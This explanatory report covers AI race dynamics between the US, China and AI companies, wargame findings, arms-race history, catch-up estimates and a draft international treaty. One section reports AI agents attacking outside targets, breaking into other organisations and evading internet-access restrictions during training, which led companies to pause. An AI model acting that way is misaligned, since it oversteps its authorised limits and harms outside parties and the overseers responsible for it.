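*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about the development of AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three of the game's organisers learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. They divide their resources between safety research and more capable AI, take political actions and can keep some moves secret. Most games outside conferences had 8 to 12 players. The players came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and training courses, and at least 39 games included people who worked on AI or its governance, or were training to.

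Players rarely cooperated in the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe. They give no count, but they refer to "the few games" in which teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI together. In those games, the organiser asked each party privately whether it would comply, and at least one usually decided to cheat. Companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was and then neglected it themselves. In almost every game, the organiser offered the team about to release the most advanced AI a chance to wait until it was safer, but no team ever accepted.

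Often more than one team finished the race on the last turn. Each then rolled dice to find out whether its system was safe, and a single failure was enough for a bad ending. In quite a few games the team in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, the danger Katzke and Futerman warned about. Some races led to last-minute negotiations, but these usually failed, and hasty agreements often collapsed into cyberattacks or fighting. In a few games somebody used nuclear weapons. The organisers became much more worried about war after running the games.

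The games that ended well nearly always involved cooperation between states. Players did best when they recognised the danger early, built trust over years and agreed on strict verification, or when they paused before anyone reached AGI. Agreements also worked better if they guaranteed that both democratic and authoritarian governments would survive, because the side behind then had less to fear from losing.

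American politics made this harder. When a dice roll replaced a Democratic president with a Republican, other countries could no longer rely on the agreements the United States had made. The players in charge of China were more consistent and took safety at least as seriously as those playing the United States. This is better evidence of how the players imagined China than of how China would behave, because most of them were young, well-educated people from Europe and North America, and many were more comfortable playing Western roles.

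The game slightly supports the view that only a few actors matter. In early versions, the designers tried adding teams that could neither do advanced AI research nor regulate it directly. Those teams had little to do and rarely changed the outcome. But the designers decided what each team could do, so a game like this can't show whether smaller countries will catch up. They also admit that they left out start-ups, which turned out to develop many of the best systems.

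There are other reasons for caution. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, made AI progress faster than they expected in reality, and gave each team its own conditions for victory. The three organisers helped design the game, decided the results of many moves and then wrote the paper. They had written records from only 17 of the 43 games. The players in all five conference games were effective altruists, who tend to worry about AI already. Players also know that nobody will die if they lose. The games are useful for finding ways an agreement might fail, but they can't show how likely each one is.

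### Do arms races lead to war?

The historical record should be a better guide to that last question, at least for weapons. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with three of the other 71.

Critics pointed out that Wallace treated each pair of opponents in the world wars as a separate case, so two wars supplied a large part of his evidence. His measure could also count a race when only one side had been arming quickly. When Paul Diehl (1983) combined the related cases and counted a race only if both sides had raised military spending by at least 8% a year for three years, the connection Wallace had found almost disappeared.

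| | Disputes after an arms race | Of these, wars | Other disputes | Of these, wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 28 | 23 (82%) | 71 | 3 (4%) |
| Diehl | 12 | 3 (25%) | 74 | 10 (14%) |

Diehl still finds a higher rate of war after arms races, but with 12 cases the difference could easily be due to chance. Ten of the 13 wars in his data began without an arms race.

Susan Sample re-examined the debate in 1997 and in later work, using several measures of an arms race. She concluded that races make disputes more likely to end in war, though by much less than Wallace thought. Some countries whose disputes Diehl had counted as peaceful went to war with each other within a few years. But she found the effect only before 1945, after which great powers had nuclear weapons.

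Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that arms races cause wars. Governments that expect a war build up their forces, and governments that hate each other are more likely both to arm and to fight. Studies that look only at disputes also miss races that frighten both sides into avoiding confrontation. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) tried to solve this by identifying races between long-standing rivals whether or not a dispute followed. They still found that racing rivals were more likely to end up in disputes and wars, but their method can't rule out that the most hostile rivals were also the ones that raced.

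If an arms race itself makes war more likely, a deal between the United States and China to stop racing on AI would reduce both the dangers of the race and the risk of war. If hostility causes both the race and the risk of war, the two countries could stop racing and still fight over Taiwan. The historical figures also measure armies and military budgets, while companies build most AI, largely to make money. A rule like Diehl's would classify AI development in the two countries as an arms race even if neither government had considered the other.

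### Are the United States and China racing?

An arms race, as defined at the beginning, requires each side to speed up because it fears the other. There is plenty of evidence that the American side does this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that in 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. Democrats have thought in similar terms. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes journalists who had spoken privately with President Biden's senior officials. The officials told them that every decision was about stopping China from getting ahead, although in public they also talked about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs. The journalists summed up the officials' attitude as "Nothing else matters".

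In 2017 China's government announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The Bank of China plans to invest 1 trillion yuan in AI, and Reuters reported that the government had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. The founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, has said he aims to build AGI.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh studies AI risk at Cambridge. In a 2025 paper quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he argues that the idea of a contest between the United States and China for global dominance began as a fiction and is still one "in significant regards". A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and he finds that people promote the strong version of this idea almost exclusively in the West. Chinese officials describe AI differently. In his view, the race to AGI that does exist is mainly between American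 companies, which benefit when governments believe they must beat China whatever the consequences.

According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, OpenAI opposed rules on the use of copyrighted material by saying that they would hurt America's chances against China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't believe that a race to AGI is under way, though some of the people involved seem to think it has begun.

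A government can want to lead in AI, and spend heavily to put it in every factory and hospital, without racing to superintelligence or believing that the first country to build it will control the world. That seems to describe most of China's public policy. But public policy is weak evidence about secret plans, and a country that is behind has good reason not to announce a race. Opinion in China may also be changing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence and that some Americans had noticed.

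The same work adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold, even if it isn't racing now. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, had warned that talk of a race could raise the risk of conflict and encourage people to cut corners on safety. Such talk can turn a trust dilemma into an actual race because each government watches the other for signs of racing, and an American official who announces a race to impress Congress gives Beijing such a sign.

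Misjudging how fast a rival is moving does similar damage. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress. When DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in early 2025, commentators called it a "Sputnik moment" and American technology shares fell sharply. Later analysis suggested that the model's performance was predictable from existing trends, and some experts doubted the reported cost. The paper therefore recommends that any American government project spend heavily on finding out how advanced China's AI really is. In the late 1950s, many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, which is a reason to take this advice.

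Neither side of the argument has settled what Chinese leaders privately intend, but their intentions affect how hard a two-power deal would be to reach and how much good it would do. If China isn't racing to superintelligence, its leaders would give up little by promising not to build it, so a deal should be easier to reach. But it would also do less good, since most of the pressure on American companies would come from each other. If China is racing, a deal would be harder to reach but would do much more good.

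### Racing and restraint among American companies

A government could order the AI companies in its country to stop racing, without any treaty. Until that happens, the companies' behaviour is the best available evidence of how real AI developers treat a rival.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards weren't good enough, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the prediction in *Racing to the Precipice* that, when every team knows the others' capability, the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead. A company in a trust dilemma would also behave this way if it had concluded that the others wouldn't stop.

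A few months later, however, two AI companies paused some of their work. After OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets in July, the company paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. It reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose systems had also broken into other organisations, announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted some outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

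In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company then stopped all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported that the company also cancelled the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

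No team in *Intelligence Rising* did this. A player who delays on the last turn may lose the game, whereas OpenAI could delay a new model and still sell the old ones. The comparison suggests that companies will accept a delay when being late costs them some sales, but it is little evidence of what they would do if they thought the next model would decide everything.

OpenAI also paused without any promise from its competitors, so fear of its own systems (and perhaps of lawsuits and regulators) was enough to make it stop for a while. That fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms hold back when the risk looks high. This wasn't coordination, though. OpenAI's pause didn't stop Google from announcing its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, only days later, on 30 September. The date doesn't show that Google sped up in response.

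Amodei's September essay on slowing down tested whether the companies would act together. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the idea and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised to do the same, but neither promise included slowing down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, although his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

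In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) argued in April that an agreement should be much easier than people suppose. Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all say that AI is an enormous and imminent danger, and all four are building it. She asks what would stop them from deciding together to pause. They are rich, powerful and good at getting things done, and one of them has been on a world champion team at the negotiating game Diplomacy. She concedes that China's leader would also have to agree, but asks why that should be hopeless. She clearly doubts that he would be impossible to contact or indifferent to the danger to his own country.

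Grace is right that very few people must agree at first compared with the number of governments in the world. The laboratory results support her, since ten strangers with no way to enforce a promise usually kept it when they could see what was needed. She is also right that nobody has shown an attempt at agreement would fail, because nobody has seriously made one.

Her list is too short, however. It leaves out Zuckerberg, whose company builds advanced models and who has already disagreed that a general slowdown is needed, and the American president, who could support or obstruct a pause. Company heads also answer to boards and investors, who could replace a leader for giving up a prize they still wanted. Grace asks whether the four could persuade such people. Perhaps they could, but everyone they persuaded would have to stay convinced for as long as the pause lasted.

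Deciding what they would agree to is harder. Five people can sincerely promise to stop before AI becomes dangerous while each has a different idea of where that point is. In Barrett and Dannenberg's games, the players who didn't know the threshold also made generous pledges, but most of them then contributed less. A pause at AI's current level would avoid this problem, because everybody would know where to stop. But the companies would have to give up the next model, which may well be harmless and very profitable.

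## If the United States and China held back, how soon would others catch up?

If the United States and China stopped improving their AI models, developers in other countries would probably match those models within a few years, and perhaps in less than one. How long they took would depend mostly on how many chips they had and how quickly AI became cheaper to build.

### Who has the computing power?

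In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the world's AI supercomputers by performance and China about 15%, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) by Pilz and colleagues. Newer figures are similar. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for everybody else. Germany, Japan and France, long among the leaders in high-performance computing, now play only marginal roles.

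Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own about 71% of the world's AI computing power, so the American government could reach most of it by regulating five companies, even if some of the chips are in other countries.

China's share is harder to estimate because some of its chips are smuggled. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* says that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a unit of measurement). The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. China would then have about 2 million, or 12% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts worldwide.

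The training of the largest models is even more concentrated. In a chart by Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model).

This concentration is the main factual support for a small-group deal. In 2023 Kissinger and Allison thought only these two countries could train the most sophisticated models, and that is still nearly true. The two governments could stop almost all the training that now advances AI by controlling companies and data centres at home, whereas no two governments could similarly stop work in the world's biology laboratories.

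### Developers in other countries

The French company Mistral is the strongest developer outside the two powers. It trained its Large 4 model, launched in October 2026, on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, according to IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 38 points on a general index, the highest of any model from outside the United States and China. At least five Chinese models scored higher, and the best scored 46.

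Mistral is closer to the front in cybersecurity. On the firm's combined cyber index, Large 4 scored 50, against 56 for the best model listed. On one test of finding and fixing software flaws, it scored 82%, which Mistral calls the highest result of any model. GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%, but both had declined some of the tasks. American safeguards had in effect put an outsider first in a dangerous skill. An outsider can therefore be far behind in general and still catch up early in the ability that matters most for a particular danger.

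Japan and South Korea are also trying to catch up. In June 2026 officials told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that Chinese and Japanese models had come closer to the leaders, and faster, than intelligence agencies had expected. Japan's Noetra project plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). South Korea's science ministry reports that the country produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom, so part of the leading group already works in Britain, which a two-power deal would leave out.

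None of these countries is spending on the scale of the leaders. Five American companies expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI, while the European Union hopes to raise about €30 billion for up to seven large AI data centres. Brookings concludes that no middle power can match either leader in every area of AI, and advises middle powers to concentrate on robotics and other industrial uses.

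However, a pact could make developers in other countries more ambitious. Brookings also points out that anyone can get nearly the best Chinese models at very low cost, which gives a European company little commercial reason to spend heavily on a rival. If a pact stopped China from releasing better models, a company that kept going might soon have the best AI in the world to sell. Today's small efforts in France, Japan and South Korea are therefore a poor guide to what those countries would attempt if the United States and China stopped.

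### Who can withhold the chips?

Any of them would need advanced chips, which very few companies can make. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which produced the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, describes the supply chain in a post on countries that refuse to join. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them. TSMC needs machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, which print the tiniest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Brookings adds that Europe, Japan and South Korea together supply optics, measuring equipment, wafers and other materials.

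The United States and China therefore can't cut off an outsider's chips by themselves. They would need help from Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and probably Japan. Washington has some power over foreign suppliers because its rules cover certain equipment made abroad with American technology, but a deal that relied on withholding chips would in practice involve about six governments.

Those six could hold back new chips for a long time. China has tried to copy every step, yet Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, Huawei's share could fall to around 1% by 2028. If China can't replace these suppliers quickly, France or Japan is unlikely to do so. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) notes that even existing manufacturers need years to add capacity.

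Chips that already exist are the weak point. One hundredth of the American stock would be roughly 120,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought more than five times that many into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. Smuggling would be harder if China helped to stop it, but an outsider would need far fewer chips than China did.

### Six months and a couple of years

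Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They expect the next closest developer to catch up "likely in a couple of years" if both countries paused and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere. China's participation would mainly add the time between these two estimates.

Neither figure comes from a model of how developers catch up. Scher and colleagues cite the country comparison on Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, which charts each country's best models over time. Such a chart shows how long ago the leader reached a follower's current level. If Chinese models are now as good as American ones were six months ago, and American developers stopped today, Chinese developers should need about six months to catch up, provided nothing else changes.

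Other data support the first estimate. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Some observers see hardly any gap. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes Stanford's finding that the performance gap has "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Axios's *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) says a new Chinese model had "all but erased" the American lead. However, a small difference in score can take months to close, and Axios's example was a test of one kind of programming.

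Newer evidence suggests the second estimate is too long, at least if outsiders can keep working as they do now. Mistral's Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index, a level OpenAI's o1-mini had passed eight months earlier. The uncertainty is large, though, and the low end of Medium 3's range would put it level with the original GPT-4, which was then more than two years old.

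An estimate based on Mistral's newest model, Large 4, is similar. Large 4 scored slightly higher than a recent version of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, one person's tracker of the Artificial Analysis index, puts V4 Pro level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. If the recent version of V4 Pro is at least as good as the one in the tracker, Mistral was at most about eight months behind in October. This comparison is rough because it combines different editions of the index.

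But Mistral got that close while it could buy Nvidia's chips and learn from American and Chinese models. A pact might end both, and then catching up could take longer than a couple of years.

An outsider that reached the level at which the leaders stopped would still have to get from there to superintelligence without a leader to copy. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how long the rest of the way would take.

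### Would copying continue?

The easiest way to catch up is to download somebody else's model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, anybody can run it or train it further. Since January 2026, the best of these open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. The real lag may be longer. The average gap in score was 8 points, and the top score has risen by 14 points a year, so an 8-point rise would usually take nearly seven months. *How far behind are open models?* estimates a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably more reliable, because developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen.

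A country without an AI industry of its own can get within a year of the frontier by downloading an open-weight model, if it has the chips to run it. Stopping the leaders would not remove the copies people already have, but it would mostly stop the release of new models, because the best open-weight models come from China.

Distillation, training one model on another's answers, could continue as long as American and Chinese companies sold access to their models. It would help outsiders much more to reach the leaders' level than to go beyond it.

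Theft would also remain possible, and it would save the thief the cost of training a model. A model that a company expects to replace in six months loses its value quickly, but under a halt the same model might be among the best in the world for years, so more spies would want it. But the company would also have only one generation of models to protect and more time to improve its security.

Researchers might move as well. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. A halt would put many of them out of a job, and a few could greatly help a small foreign project. The MIRI Technical Governance Team therefore wants members of a pact to pay these researchers to do safer work and to make it illegal for the researchers to help banned projects anywhere.

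### How long would an outsider with few chips need?

The time an outsider needs to train a matching model from scratch can be estimated from two numbers. Let the leader have R times as much computing power as the outsider, and suppose that better methods divide the computing power needed for any given level of AI by g each year. After T years, the outsider can reach the leader's old level with 1/gᵀ of the original computing power. It catches up when gᵀ = R, so

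T = ln(R)/ln(g)

The best-documented value of g is 3. Ho and colleagues estimated it in 2024 from the history of AI methods, and Scher and colleagues use it in their treaty. With g = 3, an outsider with one hundredth of the leader's computing power catches up in ln(100)/ln(3), or about 4.2 years.

Progress could be faster than that. Epoch AI's data include a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 that scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier, while using about an eighth of the training compute. That would mean a g of at least 15. But Epoch AI calls its compute figure for Claude speculative, and other pairs of models give values in the thousands, which can't be the real pace of progress. Part of the gap between two models can come from one company using its chips better or learning from its rivals' models. A single invention can also cause a jump. Scher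 and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

The table shows how many years an outsider with one hundredth of the leader's computing power would need to catch up. Only the g = 3 column is based on a published estimate. The other columns use hypothetical values to show how much the result depends on this rate.

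| What happens to the outsider | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its computing power stays the same | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Its computing power grows 2.5 times a year | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| It can't buy chips and loses 20% of its stock a year | 5.3 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Research goes at half speed | 8.4 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| It loses chips and research goes at half speed | 14.1 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
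| It starts from a released model that saves 90% of the training | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The growth rate in the second row is the recent growth rate of AI chip sales worldwide. If the outsider's computing power is multiplied by h each year, the formula becomes T = ln(R)/(ln(g) + ln(h)). Here h is 2.5 in the growth case and 0.8 if the outsider loses a fifth of its computing power each year. If research runs at half speed, progress that now takes one year takes two, which halves ln(g). The 20% and 90% are only illustrations.

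Withholding chips delays an outsider much longer when methods improve slowly. At g = 3, an outsider that can buy chips at the normal pace catches up in 2.3 years, while one that can't and loses part of its stock needs 5.3. At g = 60, withholding chips adds only about three months, because the outsider soon needs very few of them. The MIRI Technical Governance Team believes that a poorly equipped state would need "many years" of research to cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, which fits the slow column but not the fast ones.

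Slowing research by half doubles the time in every column. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and leaves those below 10²² unmonitored, a hundredfold difference. At g = 3, a model that requires a banned run today could be trained in an unmonitored run after 4.2 years. The coalition could lower its limits each year, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anybody could do this and would consider it wrong to try.

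If the United States and China restricted AI research, other countries would slow down only to the extent that they depend on American and Chinese work. The chip figures and test scores don't measure that dependence. A French laboratory could still use everything the two countries had already published, and could hire researchers who didn't want to stop.

The last row shows how much time a single release can save an outsider. If the leaders published a model that saved an outsider 90% of the training, the outsider would need only half as long to catch up. If they published their best model, the outsider would catch up at once. A pact that stopped training but let companies keep releasing their existing models would therefore lose much of the time it was meant to gain. Before stopping, the leaders would need to decide what to keep secret, because nobody can recall a published model.

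### How much time would a pact buy?

If today's models are harmless, letting others catch up with them may be harmless too, so a better measure of a pact is how much it delays the first dangerous system. Suppose that building superintelligence with today's methods would take 100 times the computing power of today's best model. If the leaders kept going and multiplied their computing power by 2.5 each year, they would build it in 2.3 years at g = 3 and in 0.9 years at g = 60. An outsider that starts with one hundredth of their computing power has to make up a factor of 10,000.

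| | g = 3 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The leaders continue | 2.3 years | 0.9 years |
| They stop, and the outsider's computing power stays the same | 8.4 years | 2.2 years |
| Time gained | 6.1 years | 1.3 years |
| They stop, and the outsider's computing power grows 2.5 times a year | 4.6 years | 1.8 years |
| Time gained | 2.3 years | 0.9 years |

On these assumptions, a pact that left the chip trade alone would gain between 11 months and a little over two years, close to the "couple of years" that Scher and colleagues expected. These figures aren't forecasts, because nobody knows whether superintelligence would take 100 times today's computing power or a million times, or whether more computing power would be enough. If g is high because AI systems are helping to improve AI, it might fall sharply once the best of those systems stopped improving.

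A deal between the United States and China alone is therefore a delay. It could become a solution only if researchers learned to make superintelligence safe before the time ran out, or if the two powers brought in the remaining capable countries. (It could also turn out that no outsider tried, but the commercial prize makes that a poor thing to rely on.)

A delay of one or two years would be valuable by some standards. Amodei thinks safety researchers need about that long to greatly reduce the risk, and the leaders would have that time without a rival close behind. Lifland and MIRI want much longer. Scher and colleagues think even five years might not be enough. They would lift their restrictions only after researchers had been solving problems of this kind for years, and they say that could take decades.

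Governments could also use the time to make the pact last longer. Scher and colleagues want them to locate existing chips, because inspectors can't yet check remotely how someone is using a chip and need physical access to it. Engineers could meanwhile develop chips that report on their own use and resist tampering. Both jobs become harder as chips spread. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 Europe will have about 5% of the world's AI computing power, China 15%, and all other countries except the United States 11%. A united Europe would then have about one fourteenth of the American share. By the formula above, it could match the American level in 2.4 years at g = 3, even without buying another chip.

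The leaders would also make it easier for others to catch up if they stopped only after building AI that can do most AI research. An outsider that stole or downloaded such a system could have it do the remaining research, rather than relying mainly on its own scientists. Governments would then have to control who runs advanced models as well as who trains them, which Scher and colleagues expect to require much more invasive inspections.

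## Could a few powers bring other countries in, or hold them back?

The United States and China could probably get most countries to accept limits on AI, because most have few advanced chips and depend on trade with one or both of them. A few rich or nuclear-armed countries would be much harder to bring in. The United States and the Soviet Union tried something similar with nuclear weapons and kept the number of nuclear states low, but several other countries still built the bomb.

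### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues have written the most detailed plan of this kind, a full treaty text with a commentary on each article. The treaty would ban superintelligence everywhere until researchers know how to build it safely. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council governing the agreement, and they could admit others. The council would act only by consensus, so either country could block any decision. Each could also veto any proposal from the agreement's technical staff.

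The draft limits training compute because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

Developers also couldn't use more than 10²³ calculations to improve an existing model, because people have already downloaded many of these. The ban starts slightly below the amount of computation used for the leading models of mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations.

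Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would perform 10²² operations in about a week. At that rate, they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. Anyone with a larger cluster would have to keep it in a declared building that inspectors could enter. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would need approval to move chips afterwards. Members would also outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer.

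Countries that did not join could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. The attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the danger had passed, and it could not annex territory or overthrow the government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

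The same measures would apply to members that cheated and to countries that left. Before leaving, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

Taiwan needs a special arrangement because it makes most of the chips but China doesn't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), yet it says it is bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

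### Holding back countries that don't join

Scher and colleagues agree with Ord that nearly every country must hold back. They write that a halt "must extend to all countries", since one limited to the United States and China would gain only a couple of years. But they don't think every country has to consent before the halt begins.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes how a coalition could restrain countries outside it. Chips wear out and become obsolete, so an outsider that couldn't buy new ones would lose useful computing power each year. Inspectors would check that outsiders weren't renting members' chips over the internet. Members would forbid their citizens to fund or teach banned research abroad. They would also refuse to import AI services from outsiders, so that companies in those countries couldn't undercut more careful ones. Countries that joined could use the coalition's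 computing clusters for harmless purposes, and poorer members would get help with the costs.

Most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on the United States, China or both. A country under pressure from one can usually turn to the other, but it would lose that option if the two wanted the same thing. This is the main advantage of having both as founders.

The team admits that countries outside the agreement could cause serious trouble even if they never built superintelligence. Members would have to pay to monitor them, and might secretly move forbidden research there. Companies in countries considering membership might lobby against joining for fear of foreign competition. In the worst case, an outside country would think it could build superintelligence before anyone stopped it. Members who doubted that they could stop it might then abandon the agreement and start racing too.

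Threats of force would also work worst against the strongest outsiders. Seven countries besides the US and China have nuclear weapons. The coalition could destroy a data centre in a small country without them, but attacking one in Russia or France might start a nuclear war. With those two, it would have to rely on its leverage over trade and chips. That might be enough to sway France, whose leading AI company depends on Nvidia. Russia has already lived under heavy Western sanctions for years, although Chinese sanctions would hurt it much more.

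MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the plan to a wartime alliance. Churchill detested communism, but he sided with Stalin when Germany invaded the Soviet Union. China's Communists and Nationalists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. These examples show that bitter enemies can cooperate quickly when they face a greater danger. However, both alliances broke up soon after the common enemy surrendered, and a halt to AI might have to last for decades. Everyone could also see the German and Japanese armies, whereas many governments don't believe in the danger from superintelligence. MIRI concedes the threat isn't yet clear and hopes it will become so in time.

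### How two rivals limited the spread of nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. Nine have them today, and the United States and the Soviet Union deserve much of the credit. They co-chaired the Geneva negotiations on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and submitted identical drafts of it in August 1967.

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, compares the superpowers' cooperation to collusion between companies. Both superpowers had more influence over countries without nuclear weapons, and they could stop those countries from getting them more easily by working together. Each pressed its own allies. The United States pushed West Germany, the country that most worried the Soviet Union, to sign the treaty. It also made South Korea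 and Taiwan, which depended on American protection, give up secret weapons programmes. In 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test, and Western governments pressed South Africa to call it off.

Export controls came later. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The next year, seven supplier countries, including both superpowers, began meeting in London to agree on stricter rules, and this group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France dropped plans to sell South Korea and Pakistan plants for extracting plutonium from used fuel.

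Pakistan found another way, using designs for uranium centrifuges that the metallurgist A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands, where he had worked. It bought the parts from ordinary engineering companies in Europe. Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the NPT, and all three have nuclear weapons. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. North Korea joined in 1985, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions haven't made it stop. The superpowers also made exceptions when it suited them. The United States tolerated Israel's weapons, and in the 1980s it put less pressure on Pakistan because it needed Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Members of an AI agreement would sometimes need an outsider's help too, and would be tempted to overlook its AI development.

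Four extra nuclear states over half a century is a good result for the NPT. Scher and colleagues consider even one superintelligence built outside the agreement as dangerous as an all-out nuclear war, so the same record would be a disaster for an AI agreement. The founders of the NPT kept their own weapons, while the United States and China would have to stop building more capable AI themselves, which makes an AI agreement fairer than the NPT but harder to start.

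Chips are easier to restrict than centrifuges in one way, because only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, while Khan could buy centrifuge parts from many companies. But a thief can copy a finished AI model in full and send it over the internet, which is impossible with enriched uranium.

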